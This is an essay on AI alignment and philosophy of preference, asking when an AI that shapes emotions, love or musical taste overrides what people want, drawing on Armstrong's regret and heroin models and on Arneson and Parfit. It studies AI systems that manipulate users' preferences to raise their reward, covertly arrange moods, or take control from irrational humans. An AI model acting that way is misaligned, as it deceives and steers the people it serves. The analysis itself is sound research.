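# AI that shapes human emotions and tastes: when it overrides preferences and when it respects them

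## The question and three cases

AI systems influence what people feel and enjoy, as well as what they believe and buy. Recommender systems choose the next song or video for a user. Chatbots console people, and some users fall in love with them. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) gives the example of a casual listener whom YouTube's recommendations turn into an obsessed fan over one weekend. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems act in line with human preferences and values, therefore face a question that philosophers have long asked about parents, advertisers and governments, which is when shaping a person's feelings or tastes overrides what she wants and when it respects what she wants. The fan may well be glad of the change, but that does not obviously settle the question, because the same influence may have produced her gladness.

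### Preferences, tastes, emotions and meta-preferences

A preference is a person's ranking of one outcome over another. She may show it in what she chooses, state it, or hold it without ever acting on it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) distinguishes preferences from matters of fact because they are evaluations and each belongs to somebody. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices alone, without reference to the mind. Most economists did not go that far, and his definition is too narrow for this report because people also have preferences about things they never get to choose, such as which prize a lottery ticket will win or how they will feel at a funeral.

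A taste is a disposition to enjoy or admire some things and not others, for instance in music, art or food. Tastes influence preferences but don't determine them. A man with a taste for whisky may still prefer water when he has to drive.

An emotion is a felt response to something, and it usually involves a view of that thing and an urge to act. Someone afraid of a dog thinks the dog is dangerous and wants to back away. In the University of Leeds' *Conversational AI's empathetic responses are 'deeply morally problematic'*, the philosopher Alba Curry stresses that emotions guide how people understand the world and what they do in it, so a system that soothes an emotion also affects their understanding and actions.

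A meta-preference is a preference about one's own preferences, feelings or tastes, or about how others may change them. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) calls the kind that concerns change "preference-change preferences". People hold such preferences about AI. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that advances a position and tries to influence its users, many of them because they wanted to make their own decisions. Their answers concerned persuasion, so they don't show how many respondents would object to an AI that lifted their mood or developed their taste in music.

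All four can diverge in a single afternoon. A woman visits the house her brother has just bought. She has a taste for high ceilings and old floorboards, and she enjoys every room. She also feels envy. Yet she prefers his having the house to his losing it, and would turn down any chance to spoil the purchase. She has meta-preferences too. She would rather not envy her brother, and she would want the envy to fade because she had made peace with her own flat, not because someone had slipped her a sedative. An assistant told to help her get what she wants could find her a bigger mortgage, arrange fewer visits to her brother, or talk her out of caring about floorboards. Each would satisfy one thing she wants and frustrate another. As Kanwal and Tran point out, once preferences come in several layers, it is unclear which layer has authority.

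### Preventing, inducing, conditioning

An AI can prevent an emotion that a person would otherwise feel, or induce one that they wouldn't. It can also condition a taste by repeatedly presenting something with a reward until the person enjoys the thing for its own sake.

Inducing already happens, at least by accident. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (2025) opens with a blogger who chatted for hours with an AI character, came to prefer its company to that of almost everyone he knew, and fell in love. He wrote that he had never expected to be "so easily emotionally hijacked". One man's account shows little about how common this is, but it shows that a person can look back on a feeling both as his own and as something done to him.

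The laboratory counterpart of conditioning is evaluative conditioning, a change in liking that results from pairing stimuli. *Examining the impact of distance as a contextual cue in evaluative conditioning* describes the typical experiment, in which people see a neutral face next to pleasant images and afterwards rate the face more favourably. In a similar example from *Musical emotions in the absence of music*, a listener hears gagaku, Japanese court music, while meditating, and the music later calms her without meditation.

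These interventions differ in what they leave behind. Conditioning creates a disposition that keeps producing new preferences, such as for one concert over another or one friend's company over another's, long after the pairing has stopped. Induced love can also last, but it attaches to one person. Preventing an emotion such as grief may leave the person with nothing to examine, because he never felt it.

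### Grief, love and music

In each of the three invented cases below, an AI household assistant runs a person's calendar, speakers, lights and messages. Its designers have given it one objective, that person's lasting contentment. No advertiser pays for the result, and the AI never says anything false. Nobody asked the person beforehand or has told them since, and a year later they are content.

In the grief case, Henrik is sixty-eight. His wife Ruth died in March after forty-one years of marriage. From the day of the funeral, the AI detects the first signs of low mood in his voice and sleep and heads off each one. A friend rings at the right moment, a neighbour needs help with a fence, or the radio changes to something brisk. Henrik knows that Ruth is dead. He remembers her in detail and talks about her with affection, but he never grieves. By the following March he sleeps well, sees his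 friends more than he used to, and says he has had a good year.

In the love case, Ines, who is thirty-four and not looking for anyone, falls in love with Piet, whom the AI has picked as suitable. He is a kind, single vet who, like her, hopes to have children. The AI books her into the climbing hall on evenings when he goes, but only if she has slept well and had an easy day. On the way there it plays songs that put her in high spirits. When she is tired or cross, it finds her something else to do. Piet knows nothing of the plan, and everything Ines learns about him is true. She is in love after four months, and after a year they share a flat and she is happy.

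In the music case, Dov is twenty-nine and used to leave the room when anyone put on free jazz. The AI plays him a minute or two of it whenever something pleasant is about to happen, such as his first coffee, the end of a run, or a message from a friend. It keeps the volume low at first and lengthens the excerpts as he stops noticing them. Eight months later, he loves the style. He goes to concerts, argues about recordings, and can say what he hears in them.

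Almost all of this could happen without AI. Henrik's friends might have kept him busy, an aunt might have seated Ines next to Piet at a wedding, and plenty of people love the records their parents played at dinner. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists social imitation, parental influence and habit among the established explanations of why preferences change. Anyone who objects to what the AI did has to explain how it differs from these ordinary influences, or accept that the objection applies to many of them too.

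### Why these are harder than false beliefs

If the AI had told Henrik that Ruth was alive and travelling abroad, he might have been just as content, but the wrong would be easy to identify. The claim would be false, and his children could show him the death certificate. Dov's change in taste can't be checked against a fact in this way. He used to hear free jazz as a din and now hears it as music, and neither response is a mistake about the sounds.

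A recent experiment shows the same contrast. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 people to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. Each participant then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot instructed to raise low ratings and lower high ones, and others with a chatbot that avoided morality. When the first chatbot argued for strictness, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. When it argued for leniency, the average fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 two weeks later. Ratings in the control conversations hardly changed. Extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle anyway, which is the direction the chatbot always pushed, but the researchers report that further analyses ruled this out as the explanation.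 They also conclude that participants were unaware of the influence, though the evidence is indirect, since it rests on participants finding both chatbots equally likeable and convincing.

Earlier studies, which Teng and colleagues cite, used chatbots to weaken belief in conspiracy theories. We can say whether people in those studies ended up nearer the truth, but there is no known correct answer to whether the unfair promotion deserves a seven or an eight.

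"No fact to check against" is too strong as a general rule. Ruth really is dead, and many philosophers think grief is the fitting response to her death, so Henrik may be missing something in a way that Dov is not. Ines would also have grounds to revise her feelings if Piet were secretly cruel. But the facts about him don't fully account for her love, since there are other kind vets who climb and she loves none of them.

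It is also hard to say who should judge the change. A person who has acquired a false belief usually still has the means to correct it, since her eyesight and her ability to read a certificate still work. Dov is the natural person to ask whether his new taste is an improvement, but he is not a neutral judge, because he listens with an ear that the AI trained. His earlier self would have disagreed but was not neutral either, because he had never learned to follow the music. Ines is in a similar position, because the love she would have to assess colours her view of the months that led to it.

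### Why "do what people want" gives no answer

The natural instruction to give an AI is to do what people want, and it works tolerably well as long as those wants don't change. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe a user, Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. The assistant's training has rewarded it for her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than nagging her about vegetables, so it soothes her. Alice ends up eating badly, feels no guilt, and endorses what the assistant did, though she would have been horrified by it when she made the request. Doing what Alice wants could mean following either her original preferences or her later ones, which conflict.

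The computer scientist Stuart Russell set out the general problem in *If We Succeed* (2022). Since experience changes human preferences, he asks whether a machine should try to help the person who exists in 2022, the one who will exist in 2035, or some average over time. He also observes that a machine may subtly change someone's surroundings and so gradually mould her preferences into ones that are easier to satisfy. Satisfaction depends on the match between what a person gets and what she wants, and a system can improve the match by changing either one. If its reward depends only on the match, changing the person is rewarded as much as serving her, and is the better strategy whenever it is easier. A system can do this without malice or any concept of a preference. Russell notes that culture and propaganda have long moulded people to comply with whoever holds power.

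Carroll and colleagues use a toy model to quantify the incentive. A system can show a man called Bob conspiracy theories, which turn him into a believer, or leave him alone. Bob as he is now scores the first exposure at −100. Once he believes, he scores each further exposure at +100. A system that adds up the scores Bob gives at the time will convert him whenever the interaction runs for more than two steps, because the later scores outweigh the first. Following only Bob's initial preferences protects him here, but if he had started out as a believer, the same rule would have kept him one. I think the paper's most telling observation is that the influence can look desirable if the story changes and the numbers stay the same.

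 The numbers alone therefore cannot show whether Bob was better served.

The two kinds of success may look identical from outside. Henrik, Ines and Dov would all give their assistant the highest rating. Ashton and Franklin (2022) conclude in *The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems* that after enough interaction, nobody can tell whether a system is doing a very good job or has changed its users so that they think it is.

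It is less certain how far commercial systems already do this. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Russell argued that social media algorithms make users more extreme because extreme users' clicks are easier to predict. *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that this incentive exists in principle but doubts that it has this effect. The post argues that an algorithm probably gains far more by matching users' existing preferences, and that introducing someone to a channel she turns out to like need not change what she wants. The experiment by Teng and colleagues answers only part of this doubt. It shows that a chatbot can shift people's evaluations when instructed to, but not that systems learn to do so to get more clicks.

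Forbidding all influence would not fix the instruction either. Russell notes that newborns have nothing like an adult's preferences, so something must shape everyone's preferences. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) adds that an AI that holds users to their present values may keep them from experiences that help people grow. If an assistant had shielded Dov from every sound he disliked, it would also have influenced him.

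These cases raise three questions. Did the AI override the person's preferences, that is, make her act or feel in a way that serves them badly? Once she has the new feeling or taste and is content, does it matter where it came from? And did the AI manipulate her, that is, influence her by treating her judgement improperly? The answers can differ within a single case. If Dov never much cared what he listened to, the AI may have manipulated him without overriding anything important.

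## What it means to override a preference

To tell whether an AI has overridden a person's preferences, we need some idea of what those preferences were. Her behaviour is evidence, but it depends on both what she wants and how well she acts on it. Someone who eats a third slice of cake may want it, or may want to stop but fail to. Stuart Armstrong, then a researcher at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, built a formal model that separates these two factors, and noticed that it also provides a way to measure override.

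### Wants, planning and regret

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) sets out the full model, which describes a person by a reward function and a planner. Her reward function, R, gives every outcome a number for how much she wants it. Her planner, p, turns those wants into action, and it includes her skill, impatience, forgetfulness and bias. Feeding R into p produces her policy, π, which lists what she would do in every situation, including those in which someone drugs or deceives her, so p(R) = π. A planner and reward function are compatible with her actual policy if together they produce it. The cake eater's behaviour is compatible with a love of cake and a good planner, and equally with a wish to stop and a weak planner.

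Now let an AI take some action, A. V^π(R|A) is the reward she can expect, scored by R, if she behaves after A as she really would. V*(R|A) is the reward she could expect if she behaved after A in the best way open to her. The regret is the gap between them:

V*(R|A) − V^π(R|A)

The larger the gap, the more A overrides R. "Regret" is a technical term here, and the person need not feel any. Suppose a woman values a full night's sleep at 10 and three more episodes of a series at 4. An app plays the next episode automatically, and she watches until 2 a.m. She could have switched it off and slept, so the regret is 10 − 4 = 6. On nights when the app stops after one episode, she goes to bed and the regret is zero.

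Armstrong argues that making someone less rational is closely related to changing what she wants. What she does after A is bad for R, but it would suit some other reward function rather well. Even if the app has only made her less rational, it in effect has her acting like someone who prefers television to sleep.

The measure has no neutral point, as Armstrong and Mindermann themselves point out. If the woman stays up too late even without an app, an AI that leaves her alone still counts as overriding her, because she ends up with regret. An AI told to minimise regret would therefore start controlling her evenings. Armstrong compares this to asking an AI to reduce suffering, in the hope that it will cure diseases, and having it force everyone to avoid the slightest unwelcome emotion. His two posts on the measure discuss emotion only in this comparison, which concerns an instruction that goes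 too far rather than a particular feeling.

Armstrong and Mindermann concede that their model does not yet capture mental integrity or self-determination. Part of what is missing could go into the reward function R, which in their setup can score how an outcome came about as well as the outcome itself. R could then include a woman's meta-preference for making her own mistakes rather than having an AI prevent them, provided somebody knew she had it.

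### The heroin model

In 2016 Armstrong used a simple example to show how an AI can predict behaviour perfectly and still be wrong about R. The AI can force heroin on a person or refrain. She then does one of five things, ranging from strongly seeking out heroin to strongly avoiding it. What she does has almost no value in itself, but it is evidence of what she wants. She will seek heroin desperately if the AI forces it on her and will mildly avoid it otherwise.

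At first the AI knows nothing about these reactions. It has only a vague idea that people think heroin is bad. It gives a probability of 0.45 to her strongly wanting to avoid the drug and 0.45 to her mildly wanting to avoid it, and it spreads the remaining 0.1 over everything else she might want. If her aversion is strong, forcing scores −2 and refraining scores 2. If it is mild, the scores are −1 and 1. Even if the whole of the remaining 0.1 went to the possibility most favourable to heroin, under which forcing scores 2 and refraining −2, the expected scores would be:

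- forcing: 0.45 × (−2) + 0.45 × (−1) + 0.1 × 2 = −1.15
- refraining: 0.45 × 2 + 0.45 × 1 + 0.1 × (−2) = 1.15

Some of that 0.1 belongs to less extreme possibilities, so forcing really scores below −1.15 and refraining above 1.15. The AI refrains.

Then the AI learns how people react to heroin. It still assumes that the person is rational, so that whatever she seeks is what she wants. Under the only reward function on its list that fits both of her reactions, she strongly wants heroin if someone has forced it on her and mildly wants to avoid it if nobody has. This is a conditional preference, a single lasting preference whose content depends on circumstances, like wanting a coat if it is cold. Forcing heroin on her now scores 2, because she gets something she strongly wants. Refraining scores 1, because she avoids something she mildly dislikes, so the AI forces heroin on her.

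According to its own model, the AI has not changed anybody's preferences. It treats what she wants as a historical fact that it cannot influence, and it chooses the circumstances in which that fixed preference yields the most reward. Learning more about people made its conduct worse because its assumption about her planner was wrong, and no observation of her could correct it. If it had assumed instead that forced heroin makes anyone seek more heroin, whatever they wanted before, it would have inferred nothing about her wants from her desperate search. It would have kept its original estimate and not forced heroin on her.

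Readers of the model objected that the person never chooses whether the AI forces heroin on her. Her behaviour therefore shows how she ranks her options with the drug and without it, but not how the two situations compare. If every outcome after heroin were worth ten points less, she would behave exactly as before, but the AI would no longer force the drug on her. One critic asked why a frantic search for heroin should be evidence that having it is wonderful rather than that going without it is terrible. Armstrong had meant the strength of her efforts to indicate the size of the reward, but that is a further assumption about her planner. So the model does not show that an AI that studies people will end up drugging them. However, the objection also implies that behaviour reveals even less about people's preferences than Armstrong had claimed.

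### Three readings of one injection

In a later example that involves the regret measure, an AI can either secretly inject someone with heroin or leave her alone. If it injects her, she will then choose more heroin, and if it doesn't, she will eat an enormous feast.

Armstrong considers two simple things she might want: pleasure, and enjoyment, by which he means pleasure that people commonly regard as genuine. Heroin scores 1 on pleasure and 0 on enjoyment, while the feast scores 1/3 on pleasure and 1/2 on enjoyment. A rational pleasure-seeker would choose heroin with or without the injection, and a rational enjoyment-seeker would choose the feast either way. Neither pattern matches her behavior, but three other combinations of planner and reward function match it exactly.

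On the conditional reading, she is rational throughout, and she wants enjoyment if she hasn't had the injection and pleasure if she has. On the overwriting reading, she wants enjoyment all along, but the injection makes her take heroin anyway. In a hybrid case, which one might call lucky compulsion, the injection makes her take heroin regardless of what she wants, but her preference has also switched to pleasure, so the compulsion happens to give her what she wants.

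| Reading | Her reward if injected | Her reward if not | Regret after the injection | What the AI should do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional preference | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | Inject |
| Lucky compulsion | 1 | 1/2 | 0 | Inject |
| Overwritten preference | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | Refrain |

Of these readings, only the overwriting one implies that the injection overrode her preferences. The regret is then 1/2, because she could still have had the feast after the injection. Her behaviour does not favour this reading over the others. Armstrong mentions that one could also model people as opiate-seekers whose rationality fails when nobody injects them. On that view, she settles for a feast worth 1/3 when she could have had heroin worth 1, so the AI overrides her preferences by not injecting her, with a regret of 2/3. Almost everyone will find this absurd, but her behaviour does not rule it out.

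Armstrong also suggests a second measure, which is whether her behaviour after A still depends on what she wants. A merely incompetent person would act differently, though still badly, if she wanted different things, whereas a person whose preferences an AI has overridden would do the same thing whatever she wanted. The two measures usually agree, but they give different results for lucky compulsion. The regret is zero because she gets what she wants, but she would have ended up with the heroin just as surely if she had wanted the feast. People who feel that something is wrong in such a case are probably responding to the lost connection between wanting and doing, which regret does not measure.

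### Why watching for longer does not help

If a person is known to be perfectly rational, enough observation will often expose wrong readings of her preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that observation is not enough once her rationality is in doubt, even if the AI knows her policy perfectly in all situations, which is the most that observation could provide. They show that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.

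To prove this, let p be the planner that ignores a person's preferences R and always outputs her actual behaviour π. It outputs the same behaviour whether she loves or hates music, so her behaviour cannot be evidence for either.

Such a planner looks contrived, but a less obvious one does similar damage. If we reverse every score in the true reward function R, and change the true planner so that it reverses the scores again before acting on them, the two reversals cancel and the behaviour is the same. For example, a daughter who visits her mother every Sunday may love her and be good at arranging visits, or she may loathe her and always act against her own wish to stay at home.

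Most of the paper explains why preferring simpler explanations, the usual scientific remedy for contrived ones, fails here. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes something. Any compatible pair must contain enough information to reproduce the person's behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than a bare description of that behaviour. Some worthless pairs come very close to this minimum. One combines the planner that ignores R with a person who wants nothing. In another, she gets a point for whatever she does and none for anything else, and she maximises points perfectly. A sensible account of her is longer because it must include more, such as which of her actions were mistakes and how bad they were. The account with all the scores reversed needs little more than an extra minus sign, so it is about as simple as the true one.

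This part of the argument is less rigorous than the theorem. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and one could design a language in which the right answer takes a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore claim only that the result holds for reasonable languages, which have no settled definition. Still, it is hard to see how a natural measure of simplicity could identify a person's mistakes when nothing in her behaviour marks them as mistakes. Armstrong and Mindermann regard the result as a case of David Hume's point that no description of how things are implies how they ought to be.

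The practical harm could be large. Drawing on earlier work by Everitt and colleagues, the paper notes that whatever an AI does for a person, its conduct is at least half as bad as the worst it could have done under some possible reward function. This worst case matters only if the AI has no grounds for dismissing the stranger reward functions.

Even slight doubt about R can lead an AI to interfere. Suppose it is 99% sure what a man wants, and his life scores 50 by those wants. It could give him a new passion that is very easy to satisfy. By his present wants, the altered life would score 49.8. But there is a 1% chance that the twisted reward function is the right one. Under that function, he really does want the new thing once he has it, and the altered life would score 100. The expected score of interfering is 0.99 × 49.8 + 0.01 × 100, or about 50.3, so the AI interferes. *Rationalising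 humans* describes an even easier way for this to happen. If the man is not fully rational, the AI can raise his score by coercing him into perfect rationality, and this gain doesn't depend on an unlikely possibility. Armstrong and Mindermann also conclude that a robot that best served human preferences would take control away from an irrational human.

### A gift of one sock

The discussion of the heroin model also produced a harmless example with the same formal structure. The AI gives someone a single sock, and she goes looking for another. As with heroin, she had no interest in the thing before the AI acted and pursues it afterwards. Yet nobody would say the gift overrode her preferences. She has always wanted socks in pairs, so the conditional reading is plainly right.

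Another example from the same discussion is a drug whose sole effect is to cure its own withdrawal symptoms. There is no reason to take it once, but an excellent reason to keep taking it. A person who keeps seeking it is rational, so her regret, measured from the moment of exposure, is zero. This measure misses the harm of the first dose, which put her in a worse position, because she then copes well with that position. Armstrong and Mindermann use a different formula that would count that harm, because it compares the AI's action with the other actions the AI could have taken. But their formula also treats every missed chance to make her better off as an override. In the injection example, on the conditional reading, it assigns a regret of 1/2 to leaving the person alone.

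Some critics felt that heroin obviously replaces what a person wants. Armstrong replied that he shared the feeling but that it doesn't help predict anything. "Heroin changed her preference" and "she always had a two-part preference about heroin" lead to identical predictions about what she will do. Assumptions about what counts as irrational have to come from outside the data. *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* makes the same point with a simple machine that presses one button until an outsider presses a switch, then presses another button until the outsider presses the switch again. Even when we know the machine's whole program, we can describe the switch either as changing what the machine wants or as a condition within a single, unchanging preference.

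The necessary assumptions do exist, since people routinely judge one another's preferences and often agree. *Normative assumptions* tries to identify them, using examples closer to tastes and emotions than heroin is. Its narrator prefers cereal to curry on most mornings and curry to cereal at every lunch. Nobody calls this irrational, because people accept that the time of day matters to what one wants to eat. They call a change of preference irrational when it follows from something they think shouldn't matter. On this view, a theory of rationality is largely an account of which factors shouldn't affect preferences.

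The post tests the idea on anchoring, the tendency to offer more for a product after hearing an unrelated high number. Almost everyone regards this as a bias. If the offer instead falls by the same amount because the seller has insulted the buyer, the change looks less like a bias. If the seller insults him in front of an audience, paying less seems perfectly reasonable. The price moves equally in all three versions, but they differ in whether people think the cause engages something the buyer cares about. The post predicts how buyers would react to insults and does not report an experiment, but the argument depends only on the reader's judgement about each version. The same question arises with engineered feelings, where people often dispute whether a mood or a song is a proper influence on what someone comes to want.

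Emotions can also be evidence about R. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a contestant at a spelling bee who gets a letter wrong, swears, calls himself an idiot and looks at his feet. Anyone watching would conclude that he wanted to spell the word correctly. This inference assumes that shame usually signals a failure to get what one wants, though they add that nobody would want an AI to minimise shame. An assistant that can change a person's moods poses a particular problem, because if it soothed their shame, it would destroy the evidence that it had served them badly.

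Assumptions of this kind make it possible to calculate override. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, simulated a service that picks one video a day for each user from a thousand. Five features of a video, such as its genre and story, appeal to the user's preferences. Five others, such as cliffhangers, act on the user's irrationalities. Users are more likely to finish a video that matches them better on all ten features, but only a match on the preference features benefits them. A system that knew everything about the users and tried to maximise completed videos got them to finish about 77% of the time. Their average reward was about −2.4, meaning they would have been better off doing something else. When a system always chose the video they would most prefer, they finished about 46% of the time, with an average reward of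 about +3.

These results depend on Gorman and Armstrong's decision, before running anything, to classify cliffhangers as an irrationality. A viewer who loves suspense would classify them as a preference, and part of the harm would disappear. Gorman and Armstrong recognise that someone has to make such decisions, and they suggest that meta-preferences could guide them, such as a wish that moral values outrank tastes or that an AI discount one's unconscious fears.

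### Love or money

Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which Alice is playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has the two remaining tens, and he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win his money and think he is unlikely to have the tens. Or she may be romantically interested in Bob, hope to flatter him by letting him win, and infer from his manner that he has the tens. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, but each can explain her call.

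Looking inside Alice's brain might help. If she decides by weighing the odds on the cards, and calls when she expects to win, she is after the money. If she decides by considering Bob's behaviour, and calls when she expects to lose, she is after Bob. But an observer can use this only if he knows which process in her brain represents the cards and which represents Bob, and he can't learn that from her behaviour either. In ordinary life, people would simply watch her on other evenings, which works because they have already made many assumptions about what people are like.

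The love case from the previous section has the same structure as the injection. When the AI arranges her good evenings around the climbing hall, Ines falls in love with Piet, and when it doesn't, she presumably goes on as she was. Her happiness is consistent with both readings of the case. On the conditional reading, she was always disposed to want a man like him if she met him while rested and cheerful. The AI then resembles the giver of the sock, and the regret is zero. On the overwriting reading, she wanted to stay single, and the songs and the timing produced an attachment that conflicts with that want. If a year alone would have scored 8 by her own lasting wants and the year with Piet scores 6, the regret is 2, however happy she is.

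Hers may be a case of lucky compulsion. It is quite possible that Piet suits her very well and that the AI's programme would have made her fall for him even if he had not. Armstrong's second measure depends on whether she would still have fallen in love if she had wanted something quite different, such as a life without children. If she would, her own wants played no part in the result and only happened to agree with it. The AI would still not have overridden her preferences, because life with Piet serves them well. Any remaining objection would have to be about how the AI treated her judgement or about a meta-preference against having her love life arranged. If she has such a meta-preference, it belongs in R, and there is some regret after all.

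To choose among these readings, we must decide which influences are irrelevant to love. Hardly anyone thinks a random number should affect whom they love. Most people accept that a good mood and a pleasant setting may, and they arrange both for their own first dates. We can't use the model to decide whether a machine-scheduled mood is more like the number or the setting, but it does show that someone must decide before "override" means anything in her case.

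### When no preference was settled

So far we have assumed that R is hidden but definite, but sometimes there may be no definite R to find. *Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable* begins with a survey of Americans in 1950. When interviewers first asked whether communist journalists should be free to report from the United States, 36% agreed, and 66% then agreed that American journalists should be free to report from the Soviet Union. When interviewers asked about the American journalists first, 90% supported them and 73% then supported the communist ones. Reversing the order of the questions doubled support for the communist journalists, though no respondent would have given the order as a reason.

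The post argues that it is a mistake to ask which answers were the real ones. Some respondents no doubt had firm views on press freedom or national security. Most had weaker views on both, and the opening question brought one of them to mind more strongly. Their values on this subject were underdetermined, meaning that nothing about them fixed a single answer.

Later research suggests that something about them was fixed all the same. *Conditional Order Effects* (Smith, 1982) examined answers to the same pair of questions from around 1980, by which time the questions referred to Russian reporters. Order still mattered. About 57% of respondents would admit the Russians if asked about them first, and about 76% if asked about American reporters first. Nearly everyone who would admit the Russians also wanted the Americans admitted to the Soviet Union, whatever the order. But among people who would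 keep the Russians out, 40% supported the American reporters when asked about them first, and only 22% did when they had already refused the Russians. These groups are small (40 and 74 people) and not strictly comparable, because the order of the questions also affected who ended up in them. Smith's explanation is that the pair of questions evokes a norm of even-handedness, so respondents who have just refused the other side feel obliged to refuse their own.

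The effect also occurs outside Cold War America and among people with more schooling. *Generalization of classic question order effects across cultures* (2020), by Tobias Stark and co-authors, tested for it among 25,640 people in the United States and eleven other countries. Respondents with more education were no less susceptible, and the strength of the even-handedness effect varied with national culture.

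If Smith is right, many respondents had a settled preference for treating both sides alike but none about whether to admit both or refuse both. An interviewer who chose the order of the questions also chose which of these two ways of being fair they would adopt, without telling them and perhaps without knowing it. This did not override their wish for fairness. In the model, several reward functions describe such a person equally well, even to herself, and each gives its own value for regret. If regret is high under all of them, the influence overrides her preferences whichever function is used. If it is high under some and zero under others, no further fact determines which value is correct.

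Whether the AI overrode a preference of Ines's depends less on anything Piet does than on what she meant by "not looking for anyone." She may have considered the matter and chosen to live alone, in which case the AI had a preference to override. Or she may never have given it much thought, and would have been happy either alone or with someone, depending on whom she met that year. In that case there was little to override. The AI made a choice that her own wants had left open, and a critic would have to explain why the AI should not have been the one to make it.

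*Our values are underdefined, changeable, and manipulable* adds two reasons to take that complaint seriously. When accidents determine what people come to value, a capable AI can steer their values by arranging the accidents. Weak values that begin by accident can also harden into part of someone's identity when others attack them. After a year with Piet, Ines would defend her love against anyone who called it an accident of scheduling. By then her preference would be settled, and a well-meaning correction could override it.

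## Whether consent before or approval after settles the matter

Behaviour leaves so much open that the obvious next step is to ask the person. The AI could have asked Ines for permission before it booked her first evening at the climbing hall, and it could ask her after a year with Piet whether she is glad. If her two answers disagree, somebody has to decide which one counts. The philosopher Richard Arneson gave an extreme case of this disagreement in a thought experiment in *Desire Formation and Human Good* (2006).

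### Arneson's pill

Arneson imagines being married to Sam, committed to his family and friends, and devoted to philosophy and mountain biking. Someone offers him a pill that will change his tastes immediately and at no cost. His old desires will disappear, and he will want only casual sex, sectarian sermons, mindless work and television. He is assured that the pill will give him more satisfaction over his lifetime. Suppose he would rather not take it but, once he had, would not want to go back.

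The argument that the pill is good for him has three premises:

1. How well a life goes for someone depends only on how much satisfaction it contains in total.
2. Satisfying a desire that the pill creates counts for as much as satisfying an equally strong desire that he already had.
3. The pill adds more satisfaction than it takes away.

This gives little weight to his present wishes, as an invented example shows. Suppose he has forty years left and would get 60 points of satisfaction a year as he is, or 80 with the pill. Suppose also that his horror at losing Sam and the rest takes away 300 points before the pill takes effect. He gets 2,400 points without the pill and 3,200 − 300 = 2,900 with it. He would still get more points with the pill if his horror were twice as strong.

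The pill works by making television satisfy a philosopher, so it is no objection that television could never satisfy him so well. How to count the loss is more open to dispute. The philosopher Chris Heathwood proposes in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism* that a satisfaction counts only when a person wants something and gets it at the same time. On this theory, someone whose taste has changed to easy listening benefits most from easy listening, whatever he used to want. Arneson would stop wanting Sam as soon as the pill worked, so on this theory his years without Sam would be no loss to him. If past desires still count to some extent, those years might be a great loss.

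The premise that new satisfactions count like old ones is harder to reject than it looks. Heathwood (2020), in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, describes a man who sticks to his usual food, which barely excites him, and has no wish to try an unfamiliar cuisine that he would love. A theory that judged both meals by his current desires would imply that the dull one is better for him. Such a theory also contradicts itself when a choice changes what someone wants, because it implies that the new life is worse for that person if they decline it and better if they accept it.

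Heathwood then applies this reasoning to a case much like Arneson's. A billionaire offers you a new city, new friends and a new career. None of these appeals to you, and you could never return to your home, family or work. A drug would gradually make you want the new life and stop missing the old one. Your present life is decent but leaves some desires unfulfilled, and the new one would satisfy far more of the desires you came to have. Heathwood accepts that the new life would be better for him, but says he wouldn't contemplate accepting the offer. He doesn't think refusing would be irrational, though he leaves open what makes the refusal rational. If he is right, a person could rationally refuse to let an AI change their desires even when the change would be best for them.

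Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, objects to judging how well a life goes by adding up satisfied desires and subtracting frustrated ones. He imagines injecting you with an addictive drug that makes you wake each morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire becomes very painful if it goes unsatisfied for an hour, but you have ample supplies, and neither the desire nor the injection is pleasant or painful in itself. The rest of your day is unchanged. You didn't want to become an addict, and you will always mildly regret it. If each morning's desire has a strength of 5 and each day's regret a strength of 1, the total over thirty years, or about 10,950 mornings, is 43,800 in favour of the drug. Parfit finds it implausible that he has done you any good.

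One fix would be to ignore any desire that a person would prefer not to have. But someone in great pain strongly wants it to stop and would prefer not to have that desire either, so this fix implies that great pain can't be bad for him. Parfit instead separates local preferences, such as wanting this morning's injection, from global ones, which are about a whole life or a part of it considered as a whole. He thinks a theory that counts only global preferences is more plausible. On that theory, the drug is bad for you even if you get every injection you want, because you would prefer not to become an addict and, once addicted, would prefer to stop being one.

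This works because the drug doesn't change your global preference. You would rank the life without addiction higher whether or not you had received the injection. Arneson's pill does change the global preference. He ranks the life with Sam first before he takes it, and the life with the television first afterwards. A theory that counts only global preferences then has two that conflict, and no obvious way to choose between them. Ines's case is similar, since she would now rank a life with Piet above her single life before.

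Heathwood doubts the original example too. On Parfit's own account of pleasure, an experience that someone wants while she is having it is pleasant, so the injections can't be as neutral as the example requires. If they are pleasant, the drug is like morning coffee, or a food that a friend introduces you to and you come to crave every day. You still wish not to be addicted, but Heathwood compares that wish to an aversion to innocent pleasures left by a severe religious upbringing. He has a point that a meta-preference is not automatically wiser than the preference it opposes. But people can have ordinary reasons for not wanting to depend on a drug, and an outsider shouldn't dismiss the wish as a relic of their upbringing without knowing that it is one.

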